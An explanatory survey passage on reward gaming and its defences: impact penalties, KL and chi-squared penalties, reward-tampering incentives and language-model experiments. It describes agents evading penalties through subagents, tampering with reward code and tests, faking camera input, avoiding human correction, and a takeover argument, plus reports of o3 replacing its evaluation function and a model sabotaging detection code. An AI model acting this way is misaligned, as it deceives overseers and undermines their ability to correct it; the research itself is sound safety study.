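Lindner and colleagues group the challenges by three choices that every impact penalty requires: what to compare the world with, how to measure the difference and how much weight to give it. Some of their objections to the first choice, including the cases where doing nothing is dangerous, already came up in the discussion of relative reachability. They add that in a chaotic environment almost any action, even moving, leads to a very different future from doing nothing. The penalty then discourages almost every action, and the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions. One suggestion is to compare the probabilities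 of outcomes, averaged over disturbances that the agent didn't cause, instead of comparing two particular futures.

The second choice includes which auxiliary goals to use. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because the penalty measures the waste's mass rather than its harm. AUP lets designers express what they care about through the auxiliary goals, but writing goals that cover every important side effect would be about as hard as writing a good reward.

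Turner and colleagues hoped to avoid much of that work by reusing what an agent has already learned. An agent might first learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make things with the factory's equipment. The values it learned on those tasks could serve as auxiliary goals when it takes on a more ambitious task. The penalty would then discourage it from breaking vases or making a mess, without a separate rule for each.

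Naiff and Goel suggest asking people to rate the impact of actions and training a model on the ratings. They think people agree more about how impactful an action is than about how good it is. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that the invasion of Poland had a large impact. This seems reasonable, but the trained model would itself be a proxy, and Naiff and Goel acknowledge that an agent might learn to exploit its mistakes.

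The weight λ is as hard to set safely as Armstrong and Levinstein's μ. In SafeLife, a final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Designers who lower λ step by step may also fail to notice when it has become too low. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't.

An impact penalty can also block large effects that people would welcome. It would discourage the system at the chemical plant from capturing carbon dioxide, even if the system found a free way to do so. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could instead prompt the agent to ask the designers what they want. That seems a better use of the measure when someone is available to answer, but the agent would still have to recognise which cases to ask about, and gaming with small, local effects would not trigger a question.

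### Acting through something else

Stuart Armstrong raised a different kind of objection. AUP measures what the agent itself is able to do, so the agent may be able to avoid the penalty by building something else to act for it. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, works through a gridworld with two buttons. Pressing the blue button is the agent's task, and pressing the red one is the auxiliary goal. Parts for a second robot lie next to the agent. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can do the following:

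1. It assembles the robot without moving from its place. It could still reach the red button just as quickly as before, so it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and then to act freely. Because of the two idle turns, switching the robot on doesn't affect the agent's own route to the red button, and again there is no penalty.
3. From then on the agent does nothing. Its action is now the same as the baseline action, so the penalty is zero whatever the robot does.

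Simulating several steps of inaction, as full AUP does, makes this harder. The robot has to preserve the agent's measured abilities for as long as the agent does nothing, and the agent plans to do nothing indefinitely. But the robot still has more freedom than the agent. In another of Armstrong's examples, which uses the inaction baseline, the agent starts eight steps from the red button and is penalised if it gets any closer. To avoid the penalty, it has to take a 28-step detour to the blue button. A robot can go straight to the blue button in nine steps, passing the red one, as long as it doesn't press the red button or take orders from the agent. If the robot did take orders, the agent could have the red button pressed sooner, which would count as a gain in ability, so the agent has to give up control of the robot to avoid the penalty.

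The same problem can arise without the second robot. Armstrong argues more generally that a penalty on what an agent could do later gives it a reason to restrict its own future actions. An agent that could stop itself from turning while it walked could also go straight past the red button, because it would no longer be able to turn aside and press it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent might persuade a person to act for it.

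This argument is theoretical and has not been tested with a trained agent. Having many auxiliary goals would make the trick harder, because the robot would have to leave the agent's ability to achieve each of them roughly unchanged. Armstrong accepts this but expects a capable agent to manage it, especially as it only needs to reduce the penalty, not remove it. Designers could also use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, which would penalise the agent for becoming better able to do that task. This blocks some of the tricks, but an agent that can restrict its own future actions can still distort the measurement. The objection applies less to penalties that count only losses, such as relative reachability.

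Naiff and Goel describe another way an agent could evade the penalty, which amounts to tampering with it. Outside a simulator, an agent has to estimate its impact from its own model of the world, which gives it an incentive to change that model so that its actions appear to have little impact. They found hardly any research on this problem for impact penalties.

### Language-model agents

Few researchers seem to have tried impact penalties on language-model agents, so they remain poorly tested on the systems where reward gaming is now most common. The closest successor to AUP is the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which keeps the form of AUP's formula but changes its inputs. A model proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default. Weaker models score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of the default.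 The method then picks the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty while the model is in use, without training it.

After each choice the weight changes by

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is 1 if the chosen action turned out to be a violation and 0 if not, α is the violation rate that the designers will tolerate, and η is a step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless choice lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless choices to cancel one violation, which is why the long-run rate settles near one in twenty.

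The researchers tested this on 300 real software issues, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing three patches for each and ten instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewing them. In about half the cases, they had told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0 percent of the issues, but 55.0 percent of the chosen patches contained a planted flaw. Always choosing the default patch solved 12.0 percent with no planted flaws. With a target of 5 percent, the method chose a flawed patch 5.0 percent of the time and solved 14.3 percent of the issues, giving up most of the benefit of the better patches. The tradeoff was better in one of two text-based games, where the method cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward.

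The difficulty with using this method against reward gaming is that the weight rises only when someone discovers a violation. Undetected gaming would count as a harmless choice and lower the weight. The method is also far removed from measuring abilities. The reviewers could well object to an overwritten test file, which AUP would ignore, but they would then be acting as monitors. And because the penalty counts differences in both directions, a patch that the reviewers consider cleaner than the default is also penalised for that difference.

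Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) handle side effects in language-model agents without a penalty. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, they label each tool by its effect: it computes something, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or does something irreversible such as sending an email. They train small models to ask the user before any irreversible action, to read data before changing it and not to repeat actions such as payments. The habit of asking carried over only partly to tools the models hadn't seen in training. Labels like these would probably have the same blind spot as AUP. Overwriting a test file can be corrected later, so the rules would allow it if the model read the file first.

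## Penalising distance from a trusted policy

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when it changes the world. The penalty most used in training language models lowers the reward when the model behaves differently from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before reinforcement learning began. AUP doesn't penalise overwriting a test file, because that leaves the agent's other abilities unchanged, but this penalty does if the reference model would rarely do it. However, it doesn't penalise a destructive action that the reference model takes just as often. Developers don't have to decide what counts as doing nothing, and they don't need a simulator, because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes.

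### The KL penalty

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. In words, take the answers that the policy gives, ask how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference model, take the logarithm and average. The result is 0 if the two behave identically. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. In practice the program charges for each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it, and adds the reward at the end.

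If the reference model cheats on one attempt in a hundred and training makes the policy cheat every time, in the same ways, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. If the reference model cheats once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8, only three times as much. In the second case, β = 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.14, far less than a reward of 1 for passing the tests. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.4, which exceeds the reward for cheating, but also the reward for an equally unusual honest solution.

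### When staying close protects the true reward

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, gives a theory of when this kind of penalty works. It assumes that designers choose a proxy because it suits the behaviour they expect. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw says the reference policy represents the behaviour designers had in mind. The proxy reward must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, but elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Gaming occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

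For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times when people are driving. But an agent that controls some of the cars at a motorway junction can raise the average speed by parking one of them on the slip road, which keeps the motorway flowing freely but leaves the cars behind it waiting forever.

This definition places a much weaker requirement on a proxy than unhackability does, and a designer could hope to meet it. However, the definition compares only averages, so a coding model that cheats on some tasks but has improved overall would not count as gaming.

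The theory then limits how much true reward a new policy can lose. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy. Write μ(s, a) for the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. This is the policy's occupancy measure. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far it has shifted:

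χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a).

A lower limit on the gain in true reward follows in three steps:

1. Split the true reward into r times the proxy reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy the remainder has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
2. The new policy's gain in true reward is then rg plus the average remainder over the states and actions it visits.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift of size χ² can lower that average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²).

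The gain in true reward is therefore at least

rg − √((1 − r²)χ²).

When r = 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1 is sure to gain at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in true reward. A policy with a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 16 looks twice as good, but its guaranteed minimum is 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8, so it may be worse than the reference policy.

*Correlated Proxies* uses a different argument to derive the limit (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r, which gives stronger guarantees of 0.5 and −0.5 in these two cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the exact worst case, rg − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)), which gives 0.8 and −0.48. All three limits are valid and lead to the same conclusion about which of the two policies is safe.

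The guarantee requires that the new policy only does things the reference policy sometimes does, since χ² is otherwise infinite. It also doesn't ensure an improvement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan construct environments in which a better policy exists but the limit never rises above zero. A developer who maximises the limit there gets a policy that performs as well as the reference policy, but no better.

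### What to measure

The theory suggests two changes to the usual penalty. One is to replace KL divergence with the square root of χ², which rises much faster when the policy does something that the reference policy rarely does. In the earlier example, always cheating had a KL divergence of 4.6 if the reference policy cheated once in a hundred attempts, and 13.8 if it cheated once in a million. The square root of χ² is about 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

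The other change is to compare the states that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. For example, if an agent gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time, its actions look almost the same, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that no penalty of this general type on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment. The distinction doesn't matter for a chatbot that writes a single answer, because the answer is all there is to compare, but it does for agents that use tools, because they don't control the tools' results.

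The researchers tested both changes in five environments:

- **Traffic:** the motorway junction, with a reference policy that imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic:** the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Blood sugar:** the true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- **Tomatoes:** a gridworld in which a watering robot can stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.
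- **Chatbot:** a small reward model serves as the proxy and one about a hundred times larger stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best weight found for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and blood-sugar figures are in thousands.

| Test | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
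|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the reference policy in every test. The usual KL penalty prevented this, but in the pandemic and blood sugar tests the agent ended up performing about as well as it had at the start. The χ² penalty improved on the reference policy in all five tests. In the pandemic test, a KL penalty on visited states scored −10.24, better than the χ² penalty, so comparing states mattered more there than using χ².

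χ² had only a small advantage over KL for the chatbot. When another language model compared the chatbot's answers with those of the reference model, the median χ² run won 52.8 percent of the time and the median KL run won 51.5 percent. But the χ² runs were more consistent, while one of the five KL runs gamed the reward and won only 11.9 percent of the time.

These results also depend on choosing the weight by looking at the true reward, which developers can't do in practice. In the traffic test, halving the weight of the χ² penalty from 0.00002 to 0.00001 took the median from −1.35 to −54.35. The theory gives a formula for the weight, but it requires r, which developers don't know if they don't know the true reward. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and chose weights from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the environment.

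Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in how the method estimates χ². It trains a second neural network to predict how much more often the policy visits a state than the reference policy does. In the original version, this network received too little training, and the policy still reached some states that the reference policy never visited. Longer training reduced the problem. Their own method maximises the exact worst case and gave better worst-case results than the original.

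### A reference model that already games

A penalty for leaving the reference policy is only as good as the reference policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show what this means when a grader simply passes or fails each answer. The policy that maximises the reward R(y) minus the KL penalty satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Every passing answer gets the same boost, so passing answers keep their relative proportions. Suppose the reference model solves a problem honestly 30 percent of the time, cheats successfully 10 percent of the time and otherwise fails. As the penalty weakens and failures disappear, the policy approaches 75 percent honest solutions and 25 percent cheating. The model now cheats two and a half times as often, although cheating makes up the same share of passing answers as before. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes more generally that a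 KL penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction. If the divergence is small and the reference model rarely games, the trained model will rarely game either, but a small divergence alone doesn't guarantee this.

Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because it changes parameters that all problems share. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with no KL penalty and a grader that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13 percent of accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, because training on the other 63 problems made that answer less likely. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16 percent on average, although individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. If larger models behave similarly, training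 will tend to amplify a cheat that works on every task, such as tampering with a shared test program.

Another problem arises if the reference model only imitates people whose behaviour developers trust. If the imitator is unsure whether a person would ever do something, it gives that action some probability, so the penalty for the action is only moderate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitator, which would rule out anything the person might never do. But there may be no policy close to such an imitator, and the agent may have to keep asking people for help.

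### Rare but enormous errors

Even if the reference model behaves well, a KL penalty can fail when the proxy reward occasionally contains an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a given value falls more slowly than exponentially as that value grows.

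For example, suppose that under the reference model the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ when t is large, and that a policy copies the reference model 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise picks an answer with an error above 10,000. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, while its true reward barely changes. Its KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02. By picking larger errors less often, the policy can keep the same proxy gain while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

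The same policy has a χ² divergence of about a million. More generally, the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations, so this trick doesn't work against a χ² penalty if the proxy reward has finite variance.

Heavy tails don't seem to be the main problem at present. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for answers with exceptional scores, but giving the best of these 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible answers. A pass-or-fail reward removes the risk from heavy tails entirely because it is bounded, but bounding a reward can cause other problems. For example, a trading agent with a bounded reward has no reason to avoid a huge loss.

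Kwa and colleagues prove that optimising with a KL penalty can raise the true reward if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. They doubt that the errors are independent, because true quality fell under strong optimisation in earlier experiments with small reward models, perhaps because answers that fool a reward model tend to be bad.

### The cost of staying close

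Developers who want a model to learn a new ability have a reason to drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training models to reason at length, omits it because such models have to move far from their initial policy. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), several other reasoning projects also dropped the penalty, while two kept it and still reported large improvements. Skywork-OR1 dropped it after a trial in which the penalty pulled the policy back to the reference model and scores on a mathematics competition then stopped rising.

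Other projects have found that a penalty makes training more stable. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed without a penalty, and one with a weight of 0.0001 prevented the collapse. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first but later got worse as it forgot earlier knowledge. At a weight of 0.0001, however, even a divergence of 13.8 produces a penalty of only about 0.001, so a penalty strong enough to stabilise training may do almost nothing to deter gaming.

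Weak or absent penalties remained common in open research in 2026. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses no penalty by default and a weight of 0.0001 for its longest runs. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the reference model would not fit in memory alongside the policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note that the developers of the open model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, but warn that doing so is risky when the grader is a reward model or another language model. o3's replacement of its evaluation function suggests that dropping the penalty may be risky with automatic tests too.

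Keeping the penalty doesn't necessarily help, either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training a model against a weak AI judge with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar gaming at every weight.

One compromise is to replace the reference model periodically with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did this because the penalty had come to dominate training. Learning can then continue, but the new reference model will also show any gaming the policy has learned by then, so the penalty no longer discourages it.

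Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the expected reward's gradient, which measures how sharply that reward changes with the model's parameters. They argue that gaming often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer makes a large difference to its score. Their penalty steers training towards flatter regions without holding the policy near its starting point. It did better than a KL penalty in their experiments with human preferences, rule-based mathematics rewards and an AI judge. But the supporting theory assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, which is often false of computer programs, because one wrong character can break them. They also do not show that the method avoids flat regions where the proxy is wrong, such as a cheat that works in many slightly different forms.

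## Planning with the present reward function

A penalty has to outweigh whatever an agent gains by gaming its reward. Everitt and colleagues instead look for agents that would gain nothing by tampering with their reward, however capable they became. They don't address badly designed rewards, so the boat in the lagoon would keep circling for the same flawed score.

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of planning with the present reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. He proposed that such a program should judge possible futures with the reward function it has now, not the one it would have by then. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation, and they draw causal influence diagrams to work out what it prevents.

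### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of what affects what when an agent makes a decision. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing influences another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

DeepMind (2022) explains the method with a single step in which a robot sees a dirty floor (S₁) and decides to sweep it (A₁). The floor becomes clean (S₂) and the robot receives a reward (R₂). In the diagram, solid arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂, and from S₂ to R₂, so the robot's action can affect its reward only through the state of the floor.

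Now suppose the robot can also edit the program that computes its reward. The diagram gains a circle θ₂ for the program, with arrows from A₁ to θ₂ and from θ₂ to R₂. This creates a second path from the action to the reward, which doesn't pass through the floor.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive, however. If the program already gave the maximum reward for every state, for example, the robot would have no reason to edit it.

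### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, so the true reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The agent actually receives

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

Each of the two parameters is a square on the grid. Its value is either 1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on the square. Both start with the wrong value, with θ_rock at 1 and θ_diamond at −1. If the agent visits a person on another square, the person sets both parameters to their correct values.

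The table shows what three plans are worth per step in a grid with one diamond and two rocks, once the agent has put everything in place.

| Plan | Reward received | Score by the starting function | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the person, then bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Flip the diamond parameter, then bring everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary agent maximises the reward it will receive, the sum of R(S_t; θ_t) over future steps t, where each state S_t is scored with the parameters in force at that step. The agent therefore flips the diamond parameter and pushes everything into the goal area, which earns it 3 points per step. It avoids the person because a visit would correct the parameters and reduce its reward to at most 1 point per step.

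An agent that plans with its present reward function maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_k), where k is the time at which it is deciding. The only change is the subscript on θ. The agent can still flip the diamond parameter, but the flip doesn't affect θ_k, so the third plan is worth only 1 to it. Bringing both rocks is worth 2, so the agent has no reason to tamper.

However, the present function is wrong, and under that function the correction counts as a loss, because visiting the person leads to a future worth −1.

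### The incentive to avoid correction

Whether the agent avoids the person depends on what it assumes about its own later decisions. Everitt and colleagues compare two designs.

In the first design, the agent expects to make its later decisions with whatever reward function it has by then. It predicts that after visiting the person it would fetch the diamond, which the present function scores at −1, so it walks around the person and collects rocks instead. The agent doesn't tamper with its own parameters, but it also prevents the people entitled to change them from doing so.

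In the second design, the agent plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, although this isn't true. It predicts that it will go on collecting rocks whether or not it visits the person, so it has no reason to avoid them. Because the person stands on its direct route, the agent walks past and receives the correction. From the next step, it plans with the corrected function and fetches the diamond.

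The second design solves the problem in this world, but it relies on a mistake deliberately built into the agent's planning. The agent doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to remove them. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the designs depends on whether such protection matters more than letting people change the reward function.

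Some common algorithms may resemble one design or the other. Q-learning assumes that the agent will always take the best-looking action next, whatever it actually does, which is close to the second design. A related method, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, and some versions may behave like the first design.

The results also depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
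- It scores states of the world and not the reward function itself.
- It gives no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction. Only the first design needs this assumption.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment on a variant of this world. The reward function correctly favoured diamonds at the start, but there were more rocks than diamonds, and the agent could change the reward function by pushing words around the grid. An ordinary agent quickly learned to do this and collect rocks. The other agent learned one set of value estimates for rocks and another for diamonds, and followed whichever set matched the current reward function. It didn't tamper, and it collected more diamonds than the ordinary agent but received less reward.

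That method needs a short list of things the reward might be about, so that the agent can learn a separate value for each. This is easy when there are only two kinds of object. A coding model would need to estimate how its work would fare under the original tests, even after it had replaced them. The researchers left practical, scalable algorithms for future work.

### Influencing the person who gives feedback

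An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to manipulate the feedback behind those changes. But designers may want an agent to anticipate corrections, for instance so that it avoids actions it might soon have to undo. Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to let an agent plan for feedback without giving it a reason to steer that feedback.

One approach is to have the agent treat the true reward as an unknown fact and human feedback as evidence about it. In the gridworld, such an agent goes straight to the person, provided it knows that the person's updates are trustworthy. Misleading the person would only spoil the evidence. But the agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to it, and the designers have to specify that relationship. They commonly assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they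 want, which is a poor description of someone the agent has deceived. If the specification is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

The other way is to have the agent work out what feedback it would have received if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the person and staying there. It then pursues the reward function that this imagined feedback would have produced. Manipulating the real person doesn't change what they would have said in the imagined case. The agent must predict the imagined feedback accurately, which it can do only if people's responses work the same way in both cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made in the imagined case.

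Both methods still give the agent a reason to learn more about what people want. This is usually welcome, but an agent could even interrogate someone by force. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent should ignore possible changes to its learning process, just as the second design above ignores changes to the reward function. People could then switch off the learning without the agent resisting. Another approach, decoupled feedback, separates the feedback from the actions the agent takes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) tests this approach with neural networks.

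### Faking what the reward function sees

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. In another version of the gridworld, the agent and its reward function receive only a camera view of four nearby squares. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds over parts of the lens, and the pictures stay there as it moves. It gets the most reward by covering all four parts and walking to the goal area. Planning with the present reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function gives a full score to a picture of four diamonds.

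Sharing a camera with the reward function gives the agent some reason to keep the view clear, since it needs to see where it is going. The agent would lose even that reason if the reward function had its own camera.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of observations and actions, including the moment when the agent stuck the pictures on. If some fixed course of action reliably completes the task, a reward function exists that rewards only that course of action. But designers who knew the right course of action could program it directly. The method also fails if the agent can replace the reward function, because the old function can't penalise anything afterwards. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising the plan itself.

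In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy: basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent with pictures on its lens still has to predict what it would see if it removed them, so it is useful for its internal model to track the real positions of the diamonds. The reward function can then use those positions instead of the image. The agent must also have no incentive to alter its internal model, which again requires it to plan as if that model would stay the same.

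This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can game it by entering internal states that the function interprets wrongly. If the agent is a neural network, designers would have to decode its internal activity accurately enough to use it as a reward, while training favoured any state that earned reward through a decoding error. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, or its beliefs won't include that information.

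### Choosing what a trained model optimises

All these remedies assume that designers can choose what an agent maximises. In the paper's pseudo-code, designers write the objective as a formula, but with a neural network they choose a training procedure, and the network may learn to pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside and ask only whether an agent that pursued the chosen objective would benefit from tampering. DeepMind raises the related difficulty of knowing whether a causal influence diagram accurately describes a training setup.

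Planning with the present reward function doesn't fit well with the usual way of training language models, because the REINFORCE update strengthens a successful cheat whatever the model was planning. The nearest equivalent would be for developers to score the model with an untouched copy of the original tests, but they would have to keep that copy out of the model's reach, so the defence would amount to protecting the grader.

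*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced system would probably tamper with its reward if nobody prevented it. Michael Cohen explains the paper's thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well: the reward depends on the number on the box, or it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The paper produces a high reward, so the agent then has reason to keep it there.

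The argument rests on several premises, which Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* summarises. Separating one that the summary combines gives six:

1. An advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of possible explanations for its reward.
2. When it is uncertain, it weighs the costs and benefits of finding out and acts on the result.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
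4. Testing the explanations against each other costs little.
5. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably gain control of its reward, unless some theoretical argument rules this out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would go further than using the piece of paper. It would use ever more energy to protect its sensors and eventually leave too little for people to grow food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the mere prospect of tampering later gives such an agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to behave well until it can take control. If so, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety.

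### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, who led the work on AUP, rejects the view of the agent that this argument assumes. In algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. The model need not represent the reward or pursue it as a goal.

Suppose a person trains a robot to pick up litter by pressing a reward button. Each press strengthens computations such as "if there is litter ahead, grab it". Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it should then seize the button, because training has strengthened computations about litter, not about reward. A robot whose goal was to pick up litter might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up litter. Selecting a system for high reward also doesn't show that the system aims at reward. Evolution selected people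 for reproductive success, but most people don't pursue it as their main goal.

Turner's objection applies to how the argument uses the second and third premises. An agent would look for the best explanation of its reward, and act on the answer, only if it already treated reward as information about its goal. The objection doesn't affect the first premise, since an agent can know exactly where its reward comes from without caring about it, or the fifth and sixth, which are about power. Turner accepts that an idealised agent built to maximise reward would tamper with it, but doubts that real training produces such an agent.

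There are good replies to Turner's original argument. A model that has to do well in many unfamiliar games must work out from the score what counts as success in each one, so broad training could favour models that reason about reward. Language models also know a lot about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked this, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward. Researchers have started to measure how often released models reason about reward.

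Tampering doesn't require reward-seeking. A model with some other goal might try to control its reward channel to stop training from changing that goal. A model might also find a way to tamper by chance, score well and become more likely to do it again.

### Experiments with language models

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* whether easy forms of gaming lead to tampering. They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, first by flattering the user's political views and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the models a task that, unlike the earlier ones, let them edit the code that computed their reward.

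A model trained on the whole series rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 percent. In 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The rate was very low, and the researchers had designed the series to encourage gaming. Still, the comparison shows that gaming learned on easy tasks can extend to the reward code without direct training. It doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, because the models may have learned a general habit of cheating rather than a desire for reward.

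By 2025, tampering had appeared without a specially built series of tasks. METR saw o3 replace its evaluation function in an ordinary test of ability. The same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on gameable coding tasks from Anthropic's own training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The model learned to game the tasks and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward gaming, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts.

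## Decoupled approval and step-by-step approval

REINFORCE strengthens actions that received high scores, so a defence for this kind of training has to control which scores affect which actions. Decoupled approval and a later method, MONA, do this by using an overseer's approval of each action instead of eventual outcomes. Approval is a number for how good the overseer judges an action to be, including its likely long-term effects. Because approval already accounts for those effects, the agent doesn't add up later scores. It learns to prefer the action with the highest immediate approval, which researchers call myopic optimisation.

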